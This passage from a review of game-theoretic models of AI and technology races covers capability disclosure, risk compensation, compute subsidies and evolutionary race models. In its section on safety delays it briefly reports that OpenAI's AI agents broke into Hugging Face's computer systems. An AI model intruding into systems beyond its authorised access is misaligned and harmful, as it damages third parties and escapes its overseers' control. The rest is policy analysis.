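with the integral running from minus infinity up to x. Without luck it reduces to x/(1 + e), again the 2016 rule. More capable states are more careful, as before.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete, and states that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. With e = 0.9 and public capabilities, the equations give these results:

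| Gap in capability | Leader's safety, m = 4 | Laggard's safety, m = 4 | Leader wins, m = 4 | Disaster risk, m = 4 | Disaster risk, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 50% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 66% | 32% | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 83% | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes close races much less dangerous. Without luck, two equal rivals drop every precaution, but with luck at m = 4, a small cut in safety barely changes the odds of winning. Luck does add some danger to lopsided races. Without it, a rival a full point behind can't win, so its recklessness harms nobody, but at m = 4 that rival wins about one race in six.

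The first of these changes is usually larger, so risk rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the cases where states know nothing or only their own capability. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when luck plays no part than when luck alone decides the race. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly above m = 20. Leading AI labs have published their results and so knew roughly where they stood, yet they kept spending significant sums on safety. The 2016 model gets this wrong, and Emery-Xu and colleagues offer their result as an explanation. Low enmity would explain the spending equally well.

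### Does luck make openness safer?

The paper's main finding is about which kind of ignorance is dangerous. Its example uses µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Without luck, private and public knowledge are equally risky at these values. The private and public figures below for m = 4 and m = 7 come from Emery and colleagues. Their draft lists an enmity of 0.2 beside these figures, but the figures match 0.9. The rest follow from the formulas.

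| Decisiveness | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The last two columns switch order at about m = 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the 2016 warning about public knowledge holds only in highly decisive races. They argue that when research is early and uncertain, it is better for rivals to see each other's capabilities, because weak states then stop cutting corners on safety.

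The switch depends on a private-knowledge formula that fails a consistency check. As µ approaches zero, the two states have the same capability and both know it, so the three scenarios become the same game and must give the same answer. In that limit, at e = 1, the formulas for no knowledge and public knowledge both give a safety level of 2/m, but the private-knowledge formula gives about 1.39/m. At m = 4, that is a disaster risk of 65 percent instead of 50 percent.

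The derivation's error is to add luck to the rival's capability and then let the rival choose its safety level as if it knew the total. In the game as described, luck arrives after both states have chosen. Solving the private case that way, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, gives a risk of roughly 23 percent at m = 4 instead of 36, which is below the 31 percent for public knowledge. At m = 3, the risk is about 12 percent with private knowledge and 18 percent with public knowledge. So in the paper's own example, private knowledge is safer on both sides of the supposed switch.

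Pairs of strong states account for much of the difference. At m = 4, take two states with capabilities of 1.37 and 1.11, both near the top of the range. If each state knows only its own capability, it expects to be ahead and takes nearly full precautions, and the risk is about 3 percent. If both capabilities are public, each state sees a close race, and the risk is about 41 percent. Openness helps two weak states, each of which would otherwise assume it is far behind. With capabilities of 0.07 and 0.33, it lowers the risk from about 52 to 41 percent, but weak states win fewer races than strong ones.

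Public knowledge is still safer than secrecy when enmity is low, µ is not too large, and there is little or no luck. But the rule that an uncertain technology favours disclosure has lost its support. The model also leaves out a separate benefit of openness, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. States that can watch each other can make their restraint conditional on what their rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

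The finding that no knowledge is at least as safe as private knowledge holds up better. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being the laggard, so it cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or hurt. Their proof uses the faulty formula, but the recalculated figures at m = 4 keep the same order, with zero risk when no state knows any capability and 23 percent when each state knows only its own. The 2022 draft also claimed that no knowledge is at least as safe as public knowledge, based on graphs at a few extreme values, but the published proposition omits this claim.

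### When the loser's safety counts too

In the 2016 model only the winner can cause a disaster. Real races involve tests along the way, and the side that eventually loses runs some of them. The United States, for instance, had a failed satellite launch in December 1957, two months before it succeeded. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average:

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

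The weight γ runs from 1, where only the winner matters, down to 0.5, where both matter equally.

When nobody knows any capability, the change multiplies the safety level in the earlier formula by 1 − e(1 − γ). With µ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and m = 5, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety level from 0.99 to 0.54 and raises the disaster risk from 1 to 46 percent. The whole increase comes from weaker incentives to be safe, since both states choose the same safety level and averaging equal levels changes nothing. A state that gives up speed to be safe now gets only half of the benefit if it wins. The other half protects it only when its rival wins, and it gains little from an enemy's safe victory.

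Economists call this a public-good problem because each side contributes too little to something that benefits both. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it to air pollution. Since 1985, they note, countries have cut sulphur emissions much further than nitrogen oxides because each country keeps more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts. With no enmity, the factor is 1 and the problem disappears.

When states know something about capabilities, the risk also rises because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful state, so giving its safety more weight lowers average safety. Weak states become somewhat more careful when their choices matter even if they lose, but in the simulations this does not offset the other effects. Among states with a good chance of winning, those of middling capability are then the most reckless. In their forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers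 worried about accidents by losers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by giving them safety knowledge.

Averaging the states' safety levels is an optimistic assumption. If two states each have a safety level of 0.8, averaging gives a disaster risk of 20 percent. If each state's project could cause a disaster independently, the risk would be 36 percent, because both projects would have to go well. Averaging also implies that a careful loser makes a reckless winner safer, which is plausible only if they share safety methods.

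Another extension lets states differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more than autocracies, by analogy with their greater concern about casualties in war. A democracy then chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, so the autocracy's lower concern reduces safety on both sides.

### Four historical races

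To illustrate the effects of knowledge, Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader and whether capabilities were public. They then judge how much risk the laggard took in each case.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low | Intercontinental missiles: high |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

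The top row shows the rule for private knowledge, where a strong state is careful and a weak one is reckless, whoever its rival is. The bottom row shows the rule for public knowledge, where a state's caution depends only on the gap in strength between the rivals.

The missile case is the most detailed. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. If the model explained the build-up, this news should have slowed it, but the American force passed 1,000 by 1965. Almost all of the build-up therefore came after the United States learned it was ahead.

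The explanation of this case also changed before publication. In an August 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that the Soviet Union went slowly because it knew it was ahead. In the published version, it bluffs to persuade the United States to give up. Both versions put the case in the same cell of the table, which suggests that the cell places few limits on how the history can be explained.

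In the space race, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. This fits the prediction that close and visible rivals speed up. The example is weaker evidence about safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the race was probably less risky than others. Their example of its dangers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

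South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race. But it was not close to a capable leader, since the United States had tested a bomb 34 years earlier. South Africa also feared isolation or retaliation by both superpowers, a reason for secrecy that the model doesn't include.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been offered as evidence that states which know they are far behind do not race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build weapons and refrained. But the treaty also offers members civilian nuclear technology, and a state that breaks out of it risks punishment. Either could explain the restraint, even if knowing the gap had no effect. North Korea did race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its high enmity. Since nobody measured enmity independently, any exception could be explained the same way.

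Their evidence on decisiveness has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries published freely. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the Manhattan Project. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A rise in m would produce this pattern, but enmity also rose over the same period, because the United States entered the war in December 1941.

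The table has one case in each cell, chosen by people who already knew how it ended, so it shows how to apply the model but can't confirm it. Testing the model would require many races, with the gap, the enmity and the precautions measured the same way in each. In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues report a fact that counts against the model. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war.

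## Waiting for safer technology, and what happens when safety gets cheaper

In the 2016 model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of it, a state picks its safety level once and would learn nothing by waiting. Often a new technology is most dangerous when it is first invented, and a state that holds off learns how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the choice of whether to wait. A state that waits gets a safer technology, but its rival may move first.

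### Three levels of knowledge

Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's. In every period, a state either waits or deploys the technology. A full deployment uses the strongest version the state can build. A partial deployment, possible from level 2 upwards, uses a weaker version that the state understands better. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, and its deployments always work and never cause a disaster.

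The choice between safer and riskier versions can apply to how a state uses a weapon as well as how it builds one. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that this made an invasion easier to stop but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Below level 3, a deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. Stronger versions are more likely to win. The chance of disaster depends only on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys, so a partial deployment is safer than a full one. If the two states deploy different versions in the same period, the stronger version takes effect first, and the weaker one matters only if the stronger one achieves nothing.

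Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1 to each state. These are the 2016 payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

Stafford and colleagues describe an equilibrium with three numbers, which give the version a state deploys when it leads 2 to 1, when it trails 1 to 2, and when both states are at level 2. Zero means the state waits. In (2, 1, 2), states deploy fully in every position. In (1, 0, 2), the leader deploys the weaker version, the laggard waits, and tied states deploy the strongest version they have.

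The analysis covers only equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and react only to current knowledge levels, which excludes promises and punishments. Where several such equilibria exist, it reports the least dangerous one, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one.

### How a safety improvement can raise the risk

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. In a race, rivals put pressure on each other to take more risks as the technology gets safer.

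In the paper's main example, one state starts at level 2 and its rival at level 1. A partial deployment has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a state below level 3 has a 25 percent chance of moving up each period. The table shows how the probability that the whole race ends in disaster changes with the danger of a full deployment. These probabilities come from solving the game with the paper's settings.

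| Disaster chance of one full deployment | Disaster risk of the race, e = 0.3 | Disaster risk of the race, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

In the column for e = 0.3, at 25 percent, full deployment is so dangerous that neither state risks it. Both wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. The equilibrium is (0, 0, 1).

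Now suppose researchers make the strongest version safer, so that its chance of disaster falls to 19 percent. Tied states prefer the strongest version once that chance is below about 20 percent. The leader anticipates this and no longer wants to wait while the laggard catches up, so it deploys the weaker version at once. The equilibrium becomes (1, 0, 2), and the race's risk of disaster rises from 4 to 10 percent.

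If the disaster chance falls further, to 16 percent, it passes another switching point near 17 percent, and the laggard deploys the only version it has. The leader responds with its strongest version, partly to finish the race before the laggard's deployment can cause a disaster. The equilibrium becomes (2, 1, 2), and the risk reaches 17 percent. Neither state can then become less cautious, so any further drop in the disaster chance lowers the risk.

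That improvement never makes up for what the states lost. Even if the strongest version became as safe as the weaker one, at 5 percent, the risk of the race would still be just over 5 percent, compared with 4 percent when the strongest version was dangerous enough to frighten everyone.

With e = 0.6, losing is worse, so states will deploy fully at much higher risk, and the switching points move to about 31 and 34 percent. If the danger of full deployment falls from 25 to 16 percent, the risk of the race falls from 27 to 17 percent, whereas at e = 0.3 the same change raises it from 4 to 17 percent. Safety research therefore lowers risk more reliably between bitter enemies, because they are already taking the risks that it reduces. Lower enmity still never makes the race more dangerous.

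The sudden jumps in risk in the table come partly from the small number of versions, since a state that changes its mind moves from a weak version to a strong one in a single step. With more versions in between, the risk would probably climb more smoothly.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. For example, major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial advance might persuade them to go ahead while much of the danger remained. They also suggest making the weaker version safer. In the e = 0.3 example, if full deployment has a 19 percent chance of disaster, halving the danger of the weaker version lowers the risk of disaster from the race from about 10 to 4 percent, because tied states then settle for that version. But if full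 deployment has a 25 percent chance of disaster, the same improvement raises the risk from the race slightly, from 3.7 to 4.0 percent, because the leader stops waiting.

### Risk compensation without a rival

Competition is not necessary for any of this. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, works through a model with a single lab. Others do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses a capability C, measured by how much the lab gains if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S), and the lab maximises

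exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is how much better the lab considers a world without its AI than a catastrophe. Raising C by a tiny amount ε increases the second factor by a proportion ε/(C + k) and reduces the first by a proportion ε/S. The lab stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k.

With k = 1 and S = 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to 47 percent. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely in this case because the lab has something to lose (k is positive) and takes risks only once the odds improve. If k = 0, the lab raises C just enough to cancel every improvement in safety, and the chance of survival is always 37 percent.

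The result depends on the lab's potential gains from capability having no limit. If C cannot exceed 3, the chance of survival is back up to 69 percent at S = 8 and reaches 83 percent at S = 16. The post compares this to aircraft. Nobody would fly regularly in machines as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by getting more people to fly. Later improvements made flying much safer, because passengers gain little from flying more recklessly.

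A reader objected that AI developers were not holding back for the sake of safety, so they had no restraint to lose. The post's writer agreed that this was mostly true at the time but thought there was a good chance it would change.

### The frustrated laggard

In the 2016 model with public knowledge, the closest races are the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that whether this holds depends on enmity and on what the laggard can do. In the example with e = 0.3 and a 25 percent danger from full deployment, a gap is safer. The risk is 4 percent when one state leads and 9 percent when both are at level 2, because the laggard waits but tied states deploy.

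The order reverses when the laggard is hostile and has a technology that might work. Stafford and colleagues model a slowly advancing technology, with a 1 percent chance of learning per period. Full deployment causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and partial deployment does so 1 percent of the time. Suppose a laggard's deployment also wins 3 percent of the time and enmity is 0.9.

The laggard deploys even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waits, it will probably lose, and its expected payoff is about −0.88. Compared with waiting, a disaster would make it worse off by only 0.12, while a win would make it better off by 0.88. The expected gain from deploying is 0.03 × 0.88, or about 0.026, and the expected loss is 0.11 × 0.12, or about 0.013. The laggard therefore deploys each period, and the race ends in disaster 41 percent of the time.

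If the laggard catches up, the risk falls to about 7 percent. At level 2 it can deploy a version that performs just as well but has only a 1 percent chance of disaster, and because it has an even chance of winning, it has much more to lose from a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would have waited, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up.

The risk depends on the product of enmity and the chance that a level-1 version ends the race in a given period. In the cases that Stafford and colleagues prove, no state deploys before mastering the technology if this product is at most twice the danger of a partial deployment. Above that, a tie is riskier than a gap, but past a higher threshold, the gap is riskier. A laggard whose technology has no real chance of winning gives up, however hostile it is. The danger comes when its technology has improved enough to give it a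 chance but not enough for it to be careful. Fernández Domingos and Han found something similar in their experiment, where participants' unsafe choices varied with their position in the race.

This makes it hard to say whether outsiders should help a laggard. Help might bring it level, and so make it cautious, or it might only turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one. Greater openness between rivals has the same double effect. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result as a reason to manipulate gaps, and would rather see outsiders reduce enmity or dissuade both sides from deploying. (Trading technology for a rival's restraint is a different kind of bargain.)

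The main results still hold in a version of the model where a disaster strikes only the state that caused it, although a leader then has no reason to deploy early to prevent an accident by its rival. They change little if the third level is no safer than the others. With three states, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard when enmity is moderate.

Two assumptions matter more: that states learn at a fixed rate however much they spend, and that a laggard's chance of success doesn't shrink as the leader pulls further ahead. If a race is effectively over once one side is far enough in front, Stafford and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting just before that point.

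### When safety costs less performance

A related 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova and colleagues, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, models companies or states that choose their performance from a continuous range. In the model, as Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes it, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a developer can reach. A breakthrough in safety research raises the safety available at each level of performance. Developers can keep their performance the same and gain the extra safety, or they can raise performance to outcompete their rivals, and this competition can use up the entire benefit.

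Developers can trade safety improvements for performance only until more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Those who care little about safety may already be at that limit, in which case any safety improvement reduces risk. More careful developers are further from it and can offset the benefit by pursuing more performance, so for them only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk. This matches the contrast between low and high enmity in Stafford and colleagues' model.

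The two differ on how often an improvement makes matters worse overall. Modeling Cooperation calls this an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice, because the improvement must work at every level of performance and the contest must have a particular form. It happens readily in Stafford and colleagues' model, where states can hold back a technology entirely and a small improvement can lead them to deploy it. Which account better describes AI depends on whether developers are holding back any technology.

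### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments and cloud companies can also change the price of safety indirectly, through the price of computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α / p^θ

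Here s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of causing none. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The exponent θ is the safety tax. When θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and the reverse holds when it is negative. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Every developer loses d if a disaster happens, whoever caused it. In the main version any developer can cause one, and in another version only the winner can.

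Suppose compute becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for both purposes. Its safety odds change by a factor of 4 to the power α − θβ. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, and its risk of causing a disaster rises from 10 to 18 percent. With θ = 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 and the risk falls to 7 percent. The threshold is θ = α/β. Developers can also change how they split their compute, but Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they solved the game for identical rivals. Cheaper compute makes the race safer when θ is below the threshold and more dangerous when it is above.

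Jensen and colleagues also consider giving one developer a discount. A large enough discount can make the risk as small as one likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. This works only if the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted a better system for its own sake, or sooner, might spend the discount on performance. Smaller discounts can make the race more dangerous by intensifying competition without ending it.

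Which developer should get a modest discount depends on the safety tax, θ. If the tax is fairly high, the discount does more good if it goes to the more productive developer, because a wider lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. Helping the weaker developer would narrow the gap, and both would skimp on safety. If the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because both are willing to invest in safety as long as neither is desperate. In one example with a very high tax, the best policy was to give no discount.

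Jensen and colleagues find that a discount should go to the more careful developer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes safety to be far easier than it is. When their beliefs differ only moderately, this discount can do more harm than good. If the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to help the one that fears it less, because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts safety sharply to catch up, while a careful one mostly stays careful.

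They found these results numerically, not by proof. Their program starts with a guess, computes each developer's best response to the other, and repeats until nothing changes. They tested each claim at many parameter values and call them "robust observations about the model's behavior". The model also has only one period, so a developer can't use this year's cheap compute to build next year's more dangerous system.

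Besides subsidies, minimum standards and customer demand can lead developers to invest in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its system. A weak minimum standard on the specialist alone can backfire, but suitable standards on both developers can improve both safety and performance, because each can then count on the other's effort. A minimum standard also limits risk compensation, since developers cannot let safety fall below the minimum. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a model bear the costs of its failures and will pay more for a safer one. More competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This result applies to failures that customers pay for, not to a shared catastrophe.

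### Does safety work slow developers down?

The models take the safety cost as given, and until recently there was little evidence for estimating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

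OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives some figures for the time and compute that safety measures take. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models takes additional compute equal to about 20 percent of the compute being monitored.

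The compute used for safety is probably the smaller part of the delay. In Gan's model, labs that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. If monitoring added 20 percent to the cost of all their research compute, Gan's formula gives about 19 months, because progress rises only with the square root of compute and the stock of chips keeps growing. Pauses and held-back releases add more delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, a week after the company again paused training of its most advanced models.

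Anthropic, a rival, did not wait and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. But the model had stronger protections against cyberattacks than earlier Sonnet models, and Anthropic said it was more than 30 percent faster than its predecessor at the same price per token. So safeguards and performance can improve together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives another example in models that reason in written steps, which perform better and are also easier to oversee. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, θ can be negative for some techniques. For monitoring it looks positive, since OpenAI applies its strictest requirements to its most capable models. Nobody has measured whether θ exceeds α/β, which determines whether cheaper compute makes the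 race safer.

The delays also weaken the objection that developers have no restraint for safety advances to reduce. According to Beaumont, OpenAI said when it paused training in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Safety research that supplies those safeguards will therefore make the next system safer and also bring it sooner. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a small safety advance can do harm in this situation, and it takes a large one to do good.

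Putting more resources into safety doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's model, racing labs put 5 percent of their compute into safety research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made every lab raise that share to 25 percent, the chance would fall to about 54 percent. If the labs instead moved at the pace that was best for them jointly, it would fall to about 4 percent.

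## Evolutionary models: developers who copy success

In the models so far, each player knows the game and works out its best reply. Evolutionary game theory asks what happens when players copy whoever is doing well. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the method to a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price on contests between animals, where a good strategy spreads because it leaves more offspring. In a race model the population consists of developers. They compete in pairs, each with a fixed strategy, and from time to time one of them compares its earnings with another's and may adopt the other's strategy. The chance that it does so is

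1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

where d is how much more the other developer earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with probability 73 percent, and one that earns 10 less with probability 27 percent. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The model's output is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy, so a strategy can prevail although nobody has reasoned that it is best.

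### The race game

Most evolutionary work on AI races starts from the model that Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (preprint 2019, journal publication 2020). Two developers race to complete W steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they finish together. In each round, a developer that plays safe bears a safety cost c and advances one step, while one that plays unsafe avoids that cost and advances v steps, where v > 1 is the speed advantage. The two also split an income b from their intermediate products each round, in proportion to their speed.

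A developer that plays unsafe in every round has a probability p_r of a disaster, and one that plays unsafe in half the rounds has half that probability. A disaster wipes out everything the developer has earned, including the prize, but does not harm its rival.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. One always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and a conditional one plays safe in the first round and then repeats its rival's previous move. The income per round, before any prize or disaster, is

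SS = b/2 − c, SU = b/(v + 1) − c, US = vb/(v + 1), UU = b/2

where the first letter is the developer's own move and the second is its rival's. Averaged over the rounds of a race, the row developer then earns:

| | Always safe | Always unsafe | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r)(vB/W + US) | (1 − p_r)(vB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r)(vB/W + UU) |
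| **Conditional** | B/(2W) + SS | UU | B/(2W) + SS |

The two cells where the conditional strategy meets the unsafe one leave out the opening round, which hardly affects the average. The prize is multiplied by v because an unsafe winner needs only W/v rounds, so the prize is worth more per round.

In the paper's main example, v = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. With p_r = 0.6, the payoffs are about:

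| | Always safe | Always unsafe | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 1 | 51 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61 | 31 | 61 |
| **Conditional** | 51 | 2 | 51 |

The conditional strategy does almost as badly against an unsafe rival as the always-safe one, even though copying the other player's last move is a good way to sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first round, the unsafe developer moves 1.5 steps while the conditional one moves 1. They go at the same speed from then on, but the unsafe developer finishes a third of a round earlier, and as in the 2016 model, a small lead is enough to win the whole prize.

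### Three zones

When the prize B comes soon, it is much larger than the income from each round, so only the terms containing B matter. In units of B/W, two safe developers earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)v/2 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one earns (1 − p_r)v and the safe one earns nothing.

A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)v/2, which means

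p_r > 1 − 1/v

Whether safe play also spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, the more likely strategy to take over is the one that earns more when half the developers use each. Game theorists call it risk-dominant. Safe developers then meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, and so do unsafe ones, so safe play spreads when 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p_r)(v + v/2), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3v)

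With a speed advantage of v = 1.5, the borders are at 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, everyone earns more by playing unsafe, and unsafe play takes over. Between the borders, in the dilemma zone, everyone would earn more by playing safe, but unsafe play still takes over. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, everyone earns more by playing safe, and safe play takes over. Han and colleagues conclude that only the dilemma zone needs regulation. A larger speed advantage moves both borders up, to 0.75 and 0.92 at v = 4.

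The dilemma zone contains both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. At v = 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to p_r = 0.67. Above that, it is a stag hunt, because safe play becomes the best reply to a safe rival. Unsafe play still prevails up to p_r = 0.78, because a safe developer earns nothing whenever it meets an unsafe one. Even in the compliance zone, unsafe play remains the best reply to an unsafe rival.

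The innovation zone exists only because the model averages earnings per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they reach it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round. Averaging this way is reasonable for firms that go straight from one product race to the next. If there is only one race, and developers care about the size of the prize but not when they win it, two safe developers share B and two unsafe ones share (1 − p_r)B. Safe play is then better for the group at any risk above zero, so the innovation zone vanishes and the dilemma zone covers risks from 0 to 0.67, regardless of the speed advantage. The advice to leave low-risk races alone therefore depends on how much an earlier arrival is worth.

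### A race with a distant prize

With W = 1,000,000, the prize adds only a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers earn almost all their income from the market. The two developers share a fixed market income, so speed does not help the group, and unsafe play benefits them only by saving the safety cost. With an income of b = 4 and a safety cost of c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each, so unsafe play is better for the group when p_r is below 0.5.

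The conditional strategy now works well because losing the first round barely lowers its payoff, and afterwards it matches its unsafe rival. It spreads against unsafe play once p_r exceeds 0.25. So when p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers play safe even though they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that in a long race regulators may need to promote risk-taking, the reverse of their advice for a short one.

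Han and colleagues also allow for monitoring. In each round there is some chance that others discover a developer's unsafe play, in which case it earns nothing that round. This makes no difference in a short race, where nearly all of the payoff comes from the prize, but it matters a great deal in a long one. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, always playing safe beats always playing unsafe at any p_r, although unsafe play is better for the group when p_r is below 0.33. They suggest monitoring less in such cases.

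This advice is weaker than the advice for short races. In the example, safety costs half of a safe developer's income. If c were 0.2 instead of 1, unsafe play would be better for the group only below p_r = 0.1 without monitoring. The payoffs also leave out the risk the conditional developer takes when it copies an unsafe rival, even though it then plays unsafe in nearly every round. If it ran the same risk as the rival, it would spread only above p_r = 0.5 in the example without monitoring. Safe play becomes better for the group at the same point, so the mismatch between 0.25 and 0.5 would disappear.

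### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race in which developers can change each other's speed. Punishers and rewarders both always play safe. A punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has played unsafe, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder gives up some speed to make a safe rival faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

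Punishment works even when it hurts the punisher as much as its target. Suppose v = 1.5 and punishment takes one unit of speed from each side. The punisher then stops, while the unsafe developer continues at 0.5 and still wins the prize, but after 198 rounds instead of 67. Its earnings per round fall so much that safe play prevails above p_r = 0.60 instead of 0.78. If punishment stops both developers for good, the dilemma zone disappears. In most social dilemmas, punishment helps only if it hurts the punisher much less than the target, so Han and colleagues regard this result as a peculiarity of races. The result also depends on averaging earnings per round, because a developer that cared only about the size of the prize would not be deterred by a delay if it still won.

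Punishment that slows the unsafe developer much more than the punisher creates what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose the punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 from its rival. It now moves at 0.7 against the unsafe developer's 0.5 and wins the race, so punishers spread even where the risk is low. At p_r = 0.1, a population of unsafe developers would earn about 67 each per round, while a population of punishers earns about 50, so by the model's measure everyone has lost a quarter of their income.

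Rewards avoid this. If a reward adds s_β to a safe rival's speed and costs the giver s_α, rewarders prevail against unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3v)

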